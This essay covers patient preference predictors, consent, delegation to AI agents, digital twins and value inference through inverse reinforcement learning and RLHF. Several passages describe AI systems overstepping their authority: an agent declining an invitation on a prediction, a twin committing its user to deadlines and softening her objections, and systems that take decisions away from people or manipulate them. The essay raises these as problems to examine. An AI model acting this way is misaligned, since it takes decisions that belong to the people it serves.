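Most people who refused the predictor and gave a reason wrote that they were unique or that their family already knew their wishes. These are doubts about whether the predictor is accurate or needed, and one that proved accurate might win some of these people over. Only a few objected in principle, out of concern about stereotypes. One wrote that being a Hispanic, Catholic gay man with a low income didn't mean he would want what other such men want. This is close to John's worry about inputs that don't fit how a person understands himself, which Mainz treats as one instance of his own objection. The worry seems rare, at least when people have to write it down unprompted.

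Mainz argues that because 15% of people refuse a predictor, using one by default is suspect. He points out that if 15% of patients wanted to refuse life support, defenders of predictors wouldn't think that this alone settled the default for everyone, and would try to find out who the 15% were. That's right if something distinguishes the two groups, but if nothing does, the majority's wish is the best evidence anyone has, about treatments as well as predictors. The survey suggests that among 1,000 patients who left no word, showing the family a prediction would go against the wishes of about 152, and withholding it would go against the wishes of about 789. Withholding it would be the better default only if those who refuse cared, on average, more than five times as much as those who accept. The survey didn't measure how much either group cared, so Mainz could still be right, but he would need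 evidence of a large difference.

All of this concerns a predictor that works from demographic groups. People might prefer a P4, since it would answer the objection that they are unique, or they might hate the idea of software reading their emails. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had forthcoming findings on how accurate patients and relatives would need a P4 to be. They also mention the survey of German doctors, who were hesitant about such tools in general and feared that care would become less individual, though they expected some gains in objectivity and time.

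A small survey suggests that attitudes to medical AI in general fit the Washington results. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* surveyed 21 members of patient councils, mostly white and highly educated. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.29 to the statement that AI has a role in health care and 1.38 to letting it make treatment decisions by itself. They were neutral, at 3.33, on whether patients need a way to opt out.

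### What surrogates want

For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, 10 of them strongly. Some valued it for reasons besides accuracy. One thought it would teach relatives what they were supposed to be deciding, which many don't understand at first. A woman deciding for her husband of more than 60 years said it might reassure her that "you're not alone in this mess". Several others liked the idea for other families but thought they already knew what their own relative wanted. Relatives who have known a patient for decades are often wrong, so some of that confidence was probably misplaced.

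By Howard and colleagues' count, 24 of the 26, supporters and critics alike, thought the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor, whatever the patient would have preferred. They argued that surrogates bear the responsibility and so should have the authority.

Howard and colleagues see a basic disagreement between patients and surrogates here, because earlier studies found that most patients want the method that best predicts their wishes, even if another would cause their family less stress. The surrogates' argument that they carry the responsibility is weaker than it sounds, because an executor is also responsible for an estate but still can't ignore the will. The argument is stronger as a point about what anyone can demand of a grieving relative, since a hospital can't make Jane's daughter find a percentage helpful.

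### Family decisions as something of value

Relatives might have a claim to decide even if a computer would guess the patient's choice more accurately. The philosopher Dan Brock described the family as a moral unit that has its own decision-making authority and helps a seriously ill person stay connected to who she is. Hilde Lindemann and James Lindemann Nelson argue that knowing someone well doesn't mean knowing which treatment she would choose, and that a good decision needn't reproduce her choice. On this view, Jane's daughter has a claim to decide because she has shared her mother's life, even if she can't predict her mother's choice as well as a computer could.

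If this means a family may decide regardless of what the patient wanted, it is very hard to accept. Jardas and colleagues imagine a 30-year-old who is unconscious after a car accident and would live another 50 good years with a short course of treatment. Nobody would let the family refuse it just because they preferred to. The same principle would put Adam's mother back in charge of his decisions.

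A more plausible version says that it is good *for the patient* to have people who share her life decide, provided she would see it that way. If a couple have settled every serious question together for 60 years, including each other's operations, and the husband falls unconscious, his wife carries on a practice they built together. He may never have had a view about ventilators apart from whatever they would have worked out between them, so predicting his individual choice would answer a question that neither of them would have asked. Many people seem to think about illness somewhat like this. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review of studies, found that most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to delegate medical decisions to their family, while Western patients leaned towards deciding alone or sharing the decision.

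The best reply is that people mostly want their relatives to decide because they think their relatives know their wishes. That was the most common explanation in Wendler and colleagues' survey. If it is the real reason, the value of family decisions depends largely on accuracy, and relatives are not very accurate.

Jardas and colleagues support this reply by reporting that only 21.8% of patients would put family involvement first when the family doesn't know their wishes. But in their own summary, Wendler and colleagues report 21.8% as the share of patients with a named surrogate who wanted their doctors to decide. Two questions may have produced the same number, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

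The reply is still good, but it probably doesn't explain everything. "They know what I want" is also the easiest reason to write on a form. When respondents were told that a predictor might make the right treatment more likely, only 13.3% chose the most accurate method even if it excluded their family from the decision, while 55.1% wanted their family to receive the prediction. Many of them no doubt expected to get both accuracy and family involvement. A better test would have people choose either relatives, who are right 68% of the time, or a predictor that is right, say, 80% of the time, to make the decision.

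Some people also want relatives there for protection. Howard and colleagues note that the preference for family decisions is especially strong among African Americans, who report more suspicion that health systems limit the treatment they can get. Five of the surrogates interviewed feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care. A daughter who predicts her parent's wishes correctly only two-thirds of the time can still notice that the hospital wants to free up the bed, and more accurate software run by the hospital wouldn't provide that protection.

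None of this rules out showing a family the prediction. Critics of the P4 worry that distressed relatives would find it hard to resist a number, and that those who disagreed with it would feel they had to prove their case. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that they could choose not to see the prediction. They add that a disagreement might show when a relative is arguing from her own needs or finances. A prediction could also help a son who has always deferred to an authoritarian father and now has to decide for him. The weakest of these replies is that families could choose not to look, because if the doctors have seen the number, the family will be arguing with people who know something they don't.

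### Asking in advance

Much of this difficulty would go away if people said beforehand how they wanted others to decide. Howard and colleagues suggest that advance directives could record process preferences, including whether to use a predictor. A form might ask Jane who should decide, whether anyone should have no say, whether her family may see a prediction, and whether the family's view or the prediction should prevail if they disagree. Space for her reasons would help too. If Adam had written that his mother no longer knew him, his doctors could at least have listened to what she remembered.

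For a P4, the form would also have to list which kinds of data Jane allows and which she excludes. Earp and colleagues propose that doctors record conversations for the model only after she agrees. They add that the hospital could run it on its own computers, so that her emails needn't go to an outside company. Someone who wants no prediction should be able to say so, and then nobody should build the model.

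Howard and colleagues would have doctors raise the subject with the future surrogate as well. If Jane wanted her daughter to follow a predictor and her daughter was unwilling to, Jane could consider naming a different surrogate. Earp and colleagues would presume in favor of using the P4 when the patient is known to have wanted it, and would otherwise let the family decide whether to consult it.

Few people will fill in such a form. In the Washington survey, 71% of respondents had no advance directive of any kind, and longer forms won't improve that. The hospital needs a default for people who don't fill one in, and the survey supports offering the prediction to the family as information, since that goes against the fewest people's wishes. Suppose Jane's son wants to see it and her daughter doesn't. The daughter is free not to look, but her reluctance isn't a good enough reason to keep it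 from her brother, because about four in five patients wanted their doctors to use such a prediction, usually by giving it to the family.

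## Can a prediction replace a person's own decision?

Jane left no instructions, so her children and doctors have to guess. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin describes a patient who did leave instructions. In her advance directive, she refused extensive palliative care in exactly the circumstances she is now in. But according to the hospital's best information, people with her characteristics have a 99.94% chance of preferring such care. The ethics board concludes that she really wants it, despite what she wrote, and the doctors provide the care. Sharadin uses the case to ask what exactly the patient's complaint would be.

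### A directive is an act

People sometimes misjudge or misstate their own preferences, so the obvious complaint that she is getting care she doesn't want may be mistaken. Still, the board was wrong to apply its 99.94% figure directly to her, because that is the share of people like her in general who would want the care, and few of them have signed a clear refusal. Of 10,000 such people, 6 would not want the care. Suppose all 6 would sign a refusal, and one in 1,000 of the others would sign one by mistake. There would then be about 10 mistaken refusals for every 6 genuine ones, so she probably does want the care, even given her directive. If only one in 10,000 would make the mistake, her refusal is probably genuine. Sharadin's point still holds, because however rare such mistakes are, a strong enough statistic would make a mistake the likelier explanation.

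She might complain instead that she wanted the hospital to follow her directive. Sharadin thinks it would be odd to want this for its own sake, like insisting on finishing a plate of food you dislike at a buffet with endless choices. He stipulates that she signed only to get the treatment she preferred. He sometimes still thinks she has a real complaint, and he tries to explain it by the weakness of statistics as evidence.

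A simpler explanation is that the hospital undid something she had done. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A performative statement does something, as saying "I resign" ends a job. A ballot is also performative. Suppose officials knew from a voter's age and address that there was a 99.94% chance she supported a different party from the one she voted for. They would still count her vote as she cast it, because a ballot is a decision, not evidence of which party she likes.

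This also answers the charge of fetishism. A voter may care only about who wins and not about her ballot paper, but officials who corrected it would still be taking her vote away. Likewise, the patient's motive for signing the directive doesn't affect whose decision it was. If she had wanted the hospital to put a prediction above her own words, she could have said so in the directive.

A directive has this authority only over the decision it makes. If it reads "no heroic measures" and the question is whether to give a week of antibiotics, it is only evidence of what the patient would want. People also make slips. Enoch imagines a composer whose score contains what looks like a mistake, and suggests that someone who corrects it may be respecting her authority over the piece. But if she is there insisting that the note is right, nobody can change it and claim to be respecting that authority.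 A hospital could treat a directive similarly. A very unusual refusal is a good reason to check whether the patient ticked the wrong box, for instance by looking at the rest of the form or asking the doctor who helped her with it, but the statistic can't prove that she did.

If a person's own decision has an authority that no prediction has, it matters how many people get to decide for themselves. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put as much effort into tools that help people record their wishes as into tools that predict them. They cite a suggestion that making a P4 accurate enough may take more work than getting more people to complete directives. That is uncertain, because earlier campaigns for advance care planning have often had low uptake, but developers can work on both kinds of tool.

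### When it matters that someone would have consented

Doctors often justify giving an unconscious woman a blood transfusion by saying she would have consented. In a 2017 article, Enoch asks how consent that nobody gave could matter, and starts with two reasons to think it can't.

One objection to relying on hypothetical consent is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until somebody uses it, just as water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't help someone who is thirsty. Another objection is that hypothetical consent seems redundant. If a woman would have agreed to being saved because she wants to go on living and finish her philosophy paper, those are already reasons to save her, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

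Enoch answers the charge that a patient's hypothetical consent is redundant by pointing out that she might have agreed for many different reasons, including fear of death, love of her family or blind obedience to doctors. It may be permissible to treat her whichever it was, so what matters is that she would have agreed. He compares this with scientific explanation. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist explaining its effects may need to know only that it is soluble. The patient's reasons also differ from the doctor's. A doctor who withholds blood from a Christian Scientist does so because the patient would have refused it, not because of Christian Science.

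Enoch responds to the point about powers with a test, which asks why actual consent matters in a given case and whether hypothetical consent serves the same purpose. Hypothetical water fails the test because people want water to quench their thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. Hypothetical consent passes or fails depending on which concern is at stake. Enoch shows this with five patients who need a transfusion. Two are Christian Scientists and two are terrified of needles, and one of each pair is conscious and refuses. The fifth is unconscious and would happily have agreed.

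| Patient | Does sovereignty count against the transfusion? | Does non-alienation? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist, refuses | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious patient afraid of needles, refuses | Yes | Hardly |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Not in the same way | Yes |
| Unconscious patient afraid of needles | Not in the same way | Hardly |
| Unconscious patient who would agree | Not in the same way | No |

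Enoch is unsure what doctors should ultimately do in some of these cases, but he is confident about the differences between them. Like Phillips and Wendler, he distinguishes a conviction from a phobia, and he uses Frankfurt's account of endorsement to do it. Passing out removes the main obstacle to treating the anxious patient, but not to treating the Christian Scientist.

This requires more of a predictor than the earlier reply about redundancy suggested. Doctors need to know that a patient's likely refusal comes from a commitment and not a phobia, though they needn't know which commitment, since being a Jehovah's Witness would count the same as being a Christian Scientist.

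A patient's commitments can also conflict with his likely choice. Enoch describes a devout but weak-willed Christian Scientist who would give in and ask for blood if he faced death. If he is awake and asks, Enoch thinks doctors clearly should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his faith is a reason to withhold blood, but his hypothetical choice is a reason to give it. Enoch doesn't know what to say about this case, except that it seems to fall somewhere between the firm believer's and the non-believer's. A predictor that correctly reported "would accept" would leave out the conflict with the patient's faith, which is what makes the case difficult.

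Sovereignty, by contrast, depends on what a person actually decides. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. If she still refuses after he insists, she violates his autonomy, although nothing he deeply cares about is at stake. She can't defend herself by saying that he would have decided otherwise under better conditions, because he has already decided, and how much salt he eats is up to him. Sex is a much more serious example. When someone has refused, no claim about what she would have agreed to in other circumstances makes it permissible. A dictator would also violate people's sovereignty, even if his policies happened to match everyone's deepest values.

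Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty, so whatever authority a predictor has lasts only while nobody can ask the patient. Suppose a P4 gives a 95% chance that Jane would refuse the ventilator. Before her doctors act on the prediction, she regains consciousness for ten minutes, understands her situation and asks for the ventilator. Just as election officials shouldn't weigh a ballot against a poll, her doctors should follow her decision without weighing it against the prediction.

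### When her choice and her commitments conflict

Jane's ten minutes are an easy case because she has capacity. Cases without capacity are harder, as Schwan shows by returning to Jill, who has capacity, and Jack, who doesn't. Both have chosen chemotherapy. Suppose doctors know for certain that it conflicts with both patients' deepest commitments. Sovereignty then favors giving chemotherapy to both, and non-alienation favors giving it to neither. The two cases are identical as far as autonomy goes, yet in practice doctors would treat Jill's choice as final and might set Jack's aside.

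Schwan concludes that capacity shouldn't be a threshold for autonomy. Capacity is evidence that a person's choice fits her commitments, but here the doctors already know that her choice doesn't. He also argues that whether a decision is properly someone's own depends on what it is about, and that decisions about a person's body are hers to make, however well she reasons. He concedes that hospitals may still need a workable rule, and that a rule based on capacity might be the best available even though it ignores some people's claims.

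The argument matters for predictors because it gives a reason not to let the software take over as soon as a patient loses capacity. If a P4 trained on the old letters of Dilara, the dementia patient who refuses dialysis, predicted that she would have accepted it, the prediction would be some evidence of what fits her commitments, but it wouldn't cancel her refusal. The doctors would still have to weigh the prediction against the refusal, and might have to hold her down to treat her. In *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* (2022), Schwan agrees with Jardas and colleagues that autonomy gives no reason to reject predictors altogether. He adds that hospitals need safeguards for the particular kinds of cases where using one could threaten a patient's autonomy. Those cases surely include patients who are refusing out loud.

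### Why a perfect prediction of consent is not consent

Even a correct prediction of what a person would decide is not that person's decision. Suppose a woman's agent declines a wedding invitation because users with similar calendars usually decline. Now suppose a far better agent, whose predictions about her are never wrong, declines because it predicts that she would. The result is what she would have chosen, and she might even be grateful. But she hasn't made the decision, and the bride has received an answer that the woman didn't give.

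A certain prediction that a person would consent shouldn't count as her consent, even if a perfect predictor would always choose as she would. If it did, a shop that could predict its customers perfectly could charge them for things they hadn't ordered, and a landlord could sign a tenant's renewal for her, because the customers and the tenant would have agreed if asked. People need the power to consent partly so that others can't bind them by correctly predicting what they would agree to, and better predictions don't reduce that need.

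Asking also has value beyond learning the answer. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent it if you just took it. Even if you are sure he would say yes, it doesn't follow that you may take the book without asking. You could also try to predict whether he would allow that, and the correct prediction is that he would not.

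A guess about what someone wants can still be legitimate when that person is conscious. People gently wake a sleeping stranger when the train reaches its last stop because they plausibly assume he would want them to. Another of Enoch's examples, adapted from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge whom nobody can warn in time because he speaks another language. It may be permissible to hold him back, since he would agree if he knew of the danger. But his rescuer has no time to ask him, and once an interpreter arrives, the man can decide for himself whether to cross.

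### How delegation differs

A person who can make a decision is also free to let someone else make it. Unlike a prediction, delegation is something she chooses, sets limits on, and can take back.

Suppose a traveller tells her assistant to book any hotel near the station for under £150, and he picks one with brown carpets that she would never have picked. She may be annoyed, but she can't complain that he took a decision that was hers, because his choice was within the limits she set. If he had booked her favourite hotel on a hunch, without instruction, he would have got a better result but exceeded his authority. Accurately predicting what someone would choose is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acting with their authority, although it is a good reason to delegate to one assistant over another.

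An instruction such as "deal with everything" sets no limits that either party could check, and a person cannot take back a decision she never hears about. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the permission a person gives software should cover a stated purpose, that she should be able to inspect and revoke it, and that its limits should depend on the risks of the domain. Permission to draft emails would then not extend to accepting a contract.

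### What people pay to keep control

Economists have tested whether people value making a decision apart from its outcome. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz had participants choose a project or delegate the choice to another person, whose interests could differ from theirs. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person before delegating. At that minimum, keeping the choice and delegating it should be worth the same to them, and each amounts to a lottery with known prizes and odds. The same participants later valued the two lotteries with no decision attached. Most valued the lottery from delegating more highly, on average by about a sixth, which means they had been giving up money to make the choice themselves.

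Owens, Grossman and Fackler found something similar in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants chose whether their payment would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Based on their own estimates of who was more likely to be right, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

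These experiments are good evidence that many people care about control for its own sake, which the preference-satisfaction view can accommodate by counting it as a process preference. They are weaker evidence about software that acts for its user. In both experiments, the alternative was another person with different interests or knowledge, not a stand-in that would choose what the participant would have chosen. The experiments also left out the main attraction of delegating, which is saving time, and people who pay to bet on their own quiz answers still hire accountants. Nor can the average premium people pay for control establish a right to it, since the patient with the directive would have the same claim on her doctors even if she had been willing to pay nothing for control.

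### Software that buys, books and writes

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta's agent, Muse, can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments on its own, according to Revell (2026), *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*.

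Meta and OpenAI both currently require a user's actual consent for purchases. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), a user can ask Muse to look for a gift, close the app and let it go on comparing options, but she must approve each purchase separately, even if she has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Dots. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint, and each approval leaves a record of what she allowed.

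The user can approve only what Muse shows her. If Muse drops a second-hand atlas from the shortlist because similar shoppers rarely buy one, she never finds out that she could have chosen it. This doesn't breach her sovereignty, since she asked for a search and can reject the results. But over time, such guesses could leave her with gifts, trips and clothes that suit similar shoppers better than they suit her.

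Approving every purchase probably won't last either. Visa expects most agent purchases to wait for the customer's approval at first, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods of time. Someone who has tapped "approve" two hundred times this month has probably stopped reading the requests, and a £60 weekly grocery limit that she thought about once may express her will better than those approvals. Setting such a limit would be real delegation, not a loss of control, provided she can see what the agent bought and cancel the arrangement.

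Spending limits don't work well for the other things agents do, though. Declining a wedding invitation costs nothing, so no limit in pounds would stop it. An act like that should be judged by whether it follows from something the user said.

| What the user has said | What the agent does | What the act rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy a ticket for Friday's 9.15 to Leeds" | Buys it | Her instruction |
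| "Get me to Leeds by noon on Friday for under £80" | Picks the 9.15 | Her instruction, plus a guess within its limits |
| "Deal with my invitations" | Declines a dinner that clashes with her trip | Her instruction, read in the ordinary way |
| "Deal with my invitations" | Declines an old friend's wedding | A guess about how much she meant to hand over |
| Nothing, but her calendar shows a meeting in Leeds | Buys a ticket | A guess |

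The wedding invitation is the difficult case because her instruction does cover it. A human assistant would still ask her, knowing that people who say "deal with my invitations" are thinking of dinners and conferences. The broader an instruction is, the more an agent must guess at its limits, and the more reason it has to check before doing anything unusual.

A rule for when to ask can start from costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. An agent built only to deliver what she prefers should ask when

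(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If returning a wrong gift costs her £20 of trouble and an interruption costs her 50p, the agent should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure. As predictions improve, such an agent asks less and less, and a perfect one would never ask. Someone who takes sovereignty seriously would add a term *S* for the wrong of settling something that was hers to settle, and ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* + *S* > *c*.

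*S* doesn't shrink as *p* approaches 1. It is close to nothing for the brand of washing powder and far more than 50p for the wedding, so the agent should ask about the wedding even if it is certain of the answer. An instruction that clearly covers the act reduces *S* to zero, because she has already settled who decides. Putting a price on *S* is a simplification, since many philosophers would say some decisions are a person's own whatever the interruption costs. Their view would lead to much the same rule for agents, with fewer exceptions.

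When the agent can't reach her, it is in the same position as the bystander at the bridge. If her flight is cancelled while she is asleep and the next one has three seats left, she would almost certainly want one of them. The agent should prefer an option she can undo, such as a reservation or a refundable ticket, and tell her as soon as she wakes.

### Digital twins

Some systems go further and speak *as* the person. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term *cognitive digital twin* for a model of how a particular person thinks, which can act as her proxy or be used by others to simulate her. In their hypothetical example, a designer named Maya builds one from her emails, meeting transcripts and past decisions. It drafts her replies, negotiates her schedule and attends minor meetings. It also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated bluntly.

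Maya wrote many of those emails to her bosses and under time pressure, so the twin may have learned how she gives in rather than what she values. Even if the twin were accurate and accepted only deadlines she would have accepted, her colleagues would believe that she had considered each deadline and agreed to it. They would hold her to it, and she might learn of it from their complaints. Bonagiri and colleagues want everyone affected to be able to tell whether an action came from the person, from the twin or from somebody using its output. Labelling the twin's messages would help her colleagues, but Maya also needs a rule that its promises don't bind her until she confirms them, except on matters she has expressly handed over.

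Their other example, Diego, is a patient with depression and anxiety whose clinic uses a simulated twin to predict how he would respond to treatments before offering them. Diego says that involving his family would be harmful, but the twin predicts that it would help. Bonagiri and colleagues ask whose account should guide his care. The answer depends on what the twin is predicting. If the question is whether he would take his medication more regularly, the twin could be right and Diego wrong, and his therapist would have good reason to raise it with him. But whether the clinic may telephone his mother is for Diego to decide, and it doesn't have his permission just because the twin predicts he would agree.

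### Showing people their own predicted choice

The clinic could instead show Diego a prediction of what he would choose and let him decide. Systems used this way would seem to avoid the objection from sovereignty altogether.

Such a system could be most useful to someone like Jill in Schwan's last version of her story. She understands her options but chooses against her deepest commitments, through weakness of will or some other error of reasoning that people with capacity can still make. If the system showed her that she had usually valued time at home over living longer, and that it had predicted she would choose palliative care, she might realise that she was choosing chemotherapy to please her brother. Or she might answer that the diagnosis had changed her mind. Either way, she would make the decision herself, with the prediction as one more thing to consider.

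A frightened patient who reads that she has an 88% chance of refusing chemotherapy may defer to the number, taking it as a finding about her true self, and refuse. The prediction would then come true partly because she saw it, and the hospital would record it as a success. Several precautions seem sensible. The system could wait until she has said what she is inclined to do. It could show her the evidence, such as her own words with their dates, before any percentage or in place of one. Researchers should measure its accuracy only on people who didn't see its predictions.

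Hospitals would also need a rule for cases where a patient's choice differs from the prediction. Schwan notes that if a patient chose against what seemed to be her commitments, people would start to doubt either that they knew her commitments or that she had capacity. When software shows a percentage, staff may find it easier to doubt the patient than the software. A predictor that is right 70% of the time will be wrong about three patients in ten, including many who have thought carefully and know what they want, so disagreeing with it should never count as a sign that a patient lacks capacity.

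## Can a person's reasons be read off their choices?

A system that showed Jill she had usually valued time at home over living longer would have to infer this from her choices, such as leaving hospital early once and later turning down a second course of treatment. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied this kind of inference since the late 1990s, mostly with simulated robots and drivers. Their results show that the values a system infers depend heavily on what it assumes about people's mistakes.

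### From behaviour to a reward function

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. A delivery robot's might award 10 points for arriving, subtract 1 for every minute and subtract 500 for hitting somebody. People write such rules badly because they forget to include things that matter to them. This one leaves out damage to property, so the robot would drive through a flower bed if that were faster.

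*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for finding a reward function that a person's observed behaviour would maximise. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) sets out the problem for someone who always acts optimally. Even then, many reward functions fit her behaviour. If every action earned zero, for example, any behaviour would be optimal. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb is to pick the reward function under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

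A system that only copies a person's choices is simpler, but it fails in new circumstances. If a system knows that a driver wants a quick journey and hates motorways, it can use that to plan a route in a town where her usual route to work is no help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers have used inferred rewards to guide self-driving cars in places the cars had not seen before.

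### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes choose what they value less, through haste or confusion. Many systems allow for this with a *noisy-choice model*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its value:

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*a*)).

Here *U*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the person, and *β* measures how reliably her choices follow her values. At *β* = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high *β* she almost always takes the best option. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

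*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (*U*(A) − *U*(B)))).

Suppose a woman chooses A over B 73% of the time. In a logistic choice model, that probability depends only on the product of *β*, which measures how consistently she chooses the option she values more, and the difference in value between A and B. Any two positive numbers whose product is about 1 therefore fit her choices equally well.

| *β* | *U*(A) − *U*(B) | Chance of choosing A | What this would mean |
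|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | She prefers A and is somewhat careless |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | She prefers A by less and is more careful |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | She prefers B and usually fails to choose it |

Watching her make a thousand more choices between A and B would only confirm the 73%. The first two explanations imply different strengths of preference for A, which matters to anyone who has to judge how strong a preference is, as Tilquin's surrogate did. The third implies that she prefers B.

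Developers use the same model to train AI systems on people's comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. People said which clip they preferred, usually within five seconds. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers, in which the difference in total reward between two clips determined the predicted odds that a person would prefer one to the other. The robot or program then learned to maximize this reward. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

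Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, with *β* fixed at 1, a 73% tendency to choose A implies a value gap of about 1.13 instead of 1, because some of the choices of B were random. So a small change in the assumptions about errors changes the inferred values.

Language models learn in the same way from comparisons between written answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula, the *Bradley-Terry model*, and calls it a useful approximation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the most common choice. The formula has no *β*, which is equivalent to setting *β* to 1 for everyone, so whatever raters tend to pick counts as what they value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rater may prefer an answer because it is longer, or because it sounds confident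 even though it is wrong. The system then learns to value length and confidence.

### Values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They treat a person's behaviour as the joint product of her reward function and her *planner*, which is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

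Their example is a woman playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may hold the one hand that beats it. She stays in. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want Bob, expect to lose because he seems so confident, and hope that losing will flatter him. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same play.

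Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless or curable. Doubling every reward changes nothing that matters, and watching someone in more environments can rule out many wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity survives even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. At least three absurd explanations would still fit her perfectly:

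- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does at each moment, and always fails.

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The programs for the three absurd explanations are very short, since each needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two more. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it also has to specify her biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

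The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a well-argued conjecture. The proof shows instead that reversing both the values and the planner in any explanation, however sensible, gives another that fits the person's choices equally well and is about as simple. In the reversed explanation, the person wants the opposite and pursues it backwards. A system that relied on simplicity alone would have no reason to prefer the woman's real values to their opposite.

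People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wishes are likely and which behaviour is roughly reasonable, and that nobody could get these from observation alone. Jane's children may therefore still know what she valued, but a developer has to put some such assumptions into a system before it can learn anything about values from behaviour.

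People reliably act against their own values in particular parts of their lives, though it is implausible that they want the opposite of everything they do. A system that makes the obvious assumption, that *β* is always positive, will therefore count phobias and addictions as values. The patient with a needle phobia refused every injection but wished she could accept one, so she fits the third row of the table, but only for needles. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts take the drug equally often, so counting the doses would not tell them apart. A stand-in that should follow a patient's convictions and not her phobias can't learn which is which from a list of her choices.

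Armstrong and Mindermann also see a danger in systems that act as well as observe. Manipulative advertisements make people buy a product, and the software behind them infers that people like it. More generally, a system designed only to satisfy the preferences of someone who makes mistakes will do better by taking decisions away from her. They acknowledge that their mathematics cannot yet represent self-determination, which is *S* in the rule for when a software agent should ask its user.

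### Two refusals

Teresa and Frank are patients in a country where families pay much of the hospital bill. Each has refused a ventilator several times, in questionnaires and once in a real illness. Teresa refuses because of her faith, which tells her not to prolong dying. Frank refuses because he is afraid of using up his family's savings. With invented values, and *β* set at 1 for both, their choices look like this:

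| | Teresa | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Value of refusing | 3, from her faith | 3, from the money saved |
| Value of accepting | 1, from the chance of recovery | 1, from the chance of recovery |
| Chance of refusing when the family pays | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of refusing when an insurer pays | 88% | 27% |

Both then fall unconscious, and this time an insurer will pay for everything. A predictor that has learned only from their choices has the same record for each, so it has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts refusal, Frank will probably die to avoid a cost that the insurer would have covered.

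Tests on the old cases wouldn't reveal the fault. Among 100 patients like Teresa and 100 like Frank, predicting refusal every time is right 88% of the time when families pay. Once the insurer pays, it is right for only about 115 patients (58%), whereas a predictor given each patient's reason would be right for about 161 (80%).

Someone who holds the preference-satisfaction view can accept all of this, because Frank's reason helps to show which option he would choose. The two views differ when knowing his reasons wouldn't make the prediction more accurate, because the endorsement test would still require the decision to rest on them. In unfamiliar situations, where a family most needs help, both views give the stand-in cause to find out the person's reasons.

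In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) describe an option as a bundle of properties, only some of which move the person. Economists usually explain choices by a ranking of options, which gives no information about any option outside it. Suppose a shopper picks a low-fat cherry yoghurt over a full-fat vanilla one. We can't predict from her ranking of the two what she will do when the shop stocks a new brand, but we can if we know that she cares about fat and fruit.

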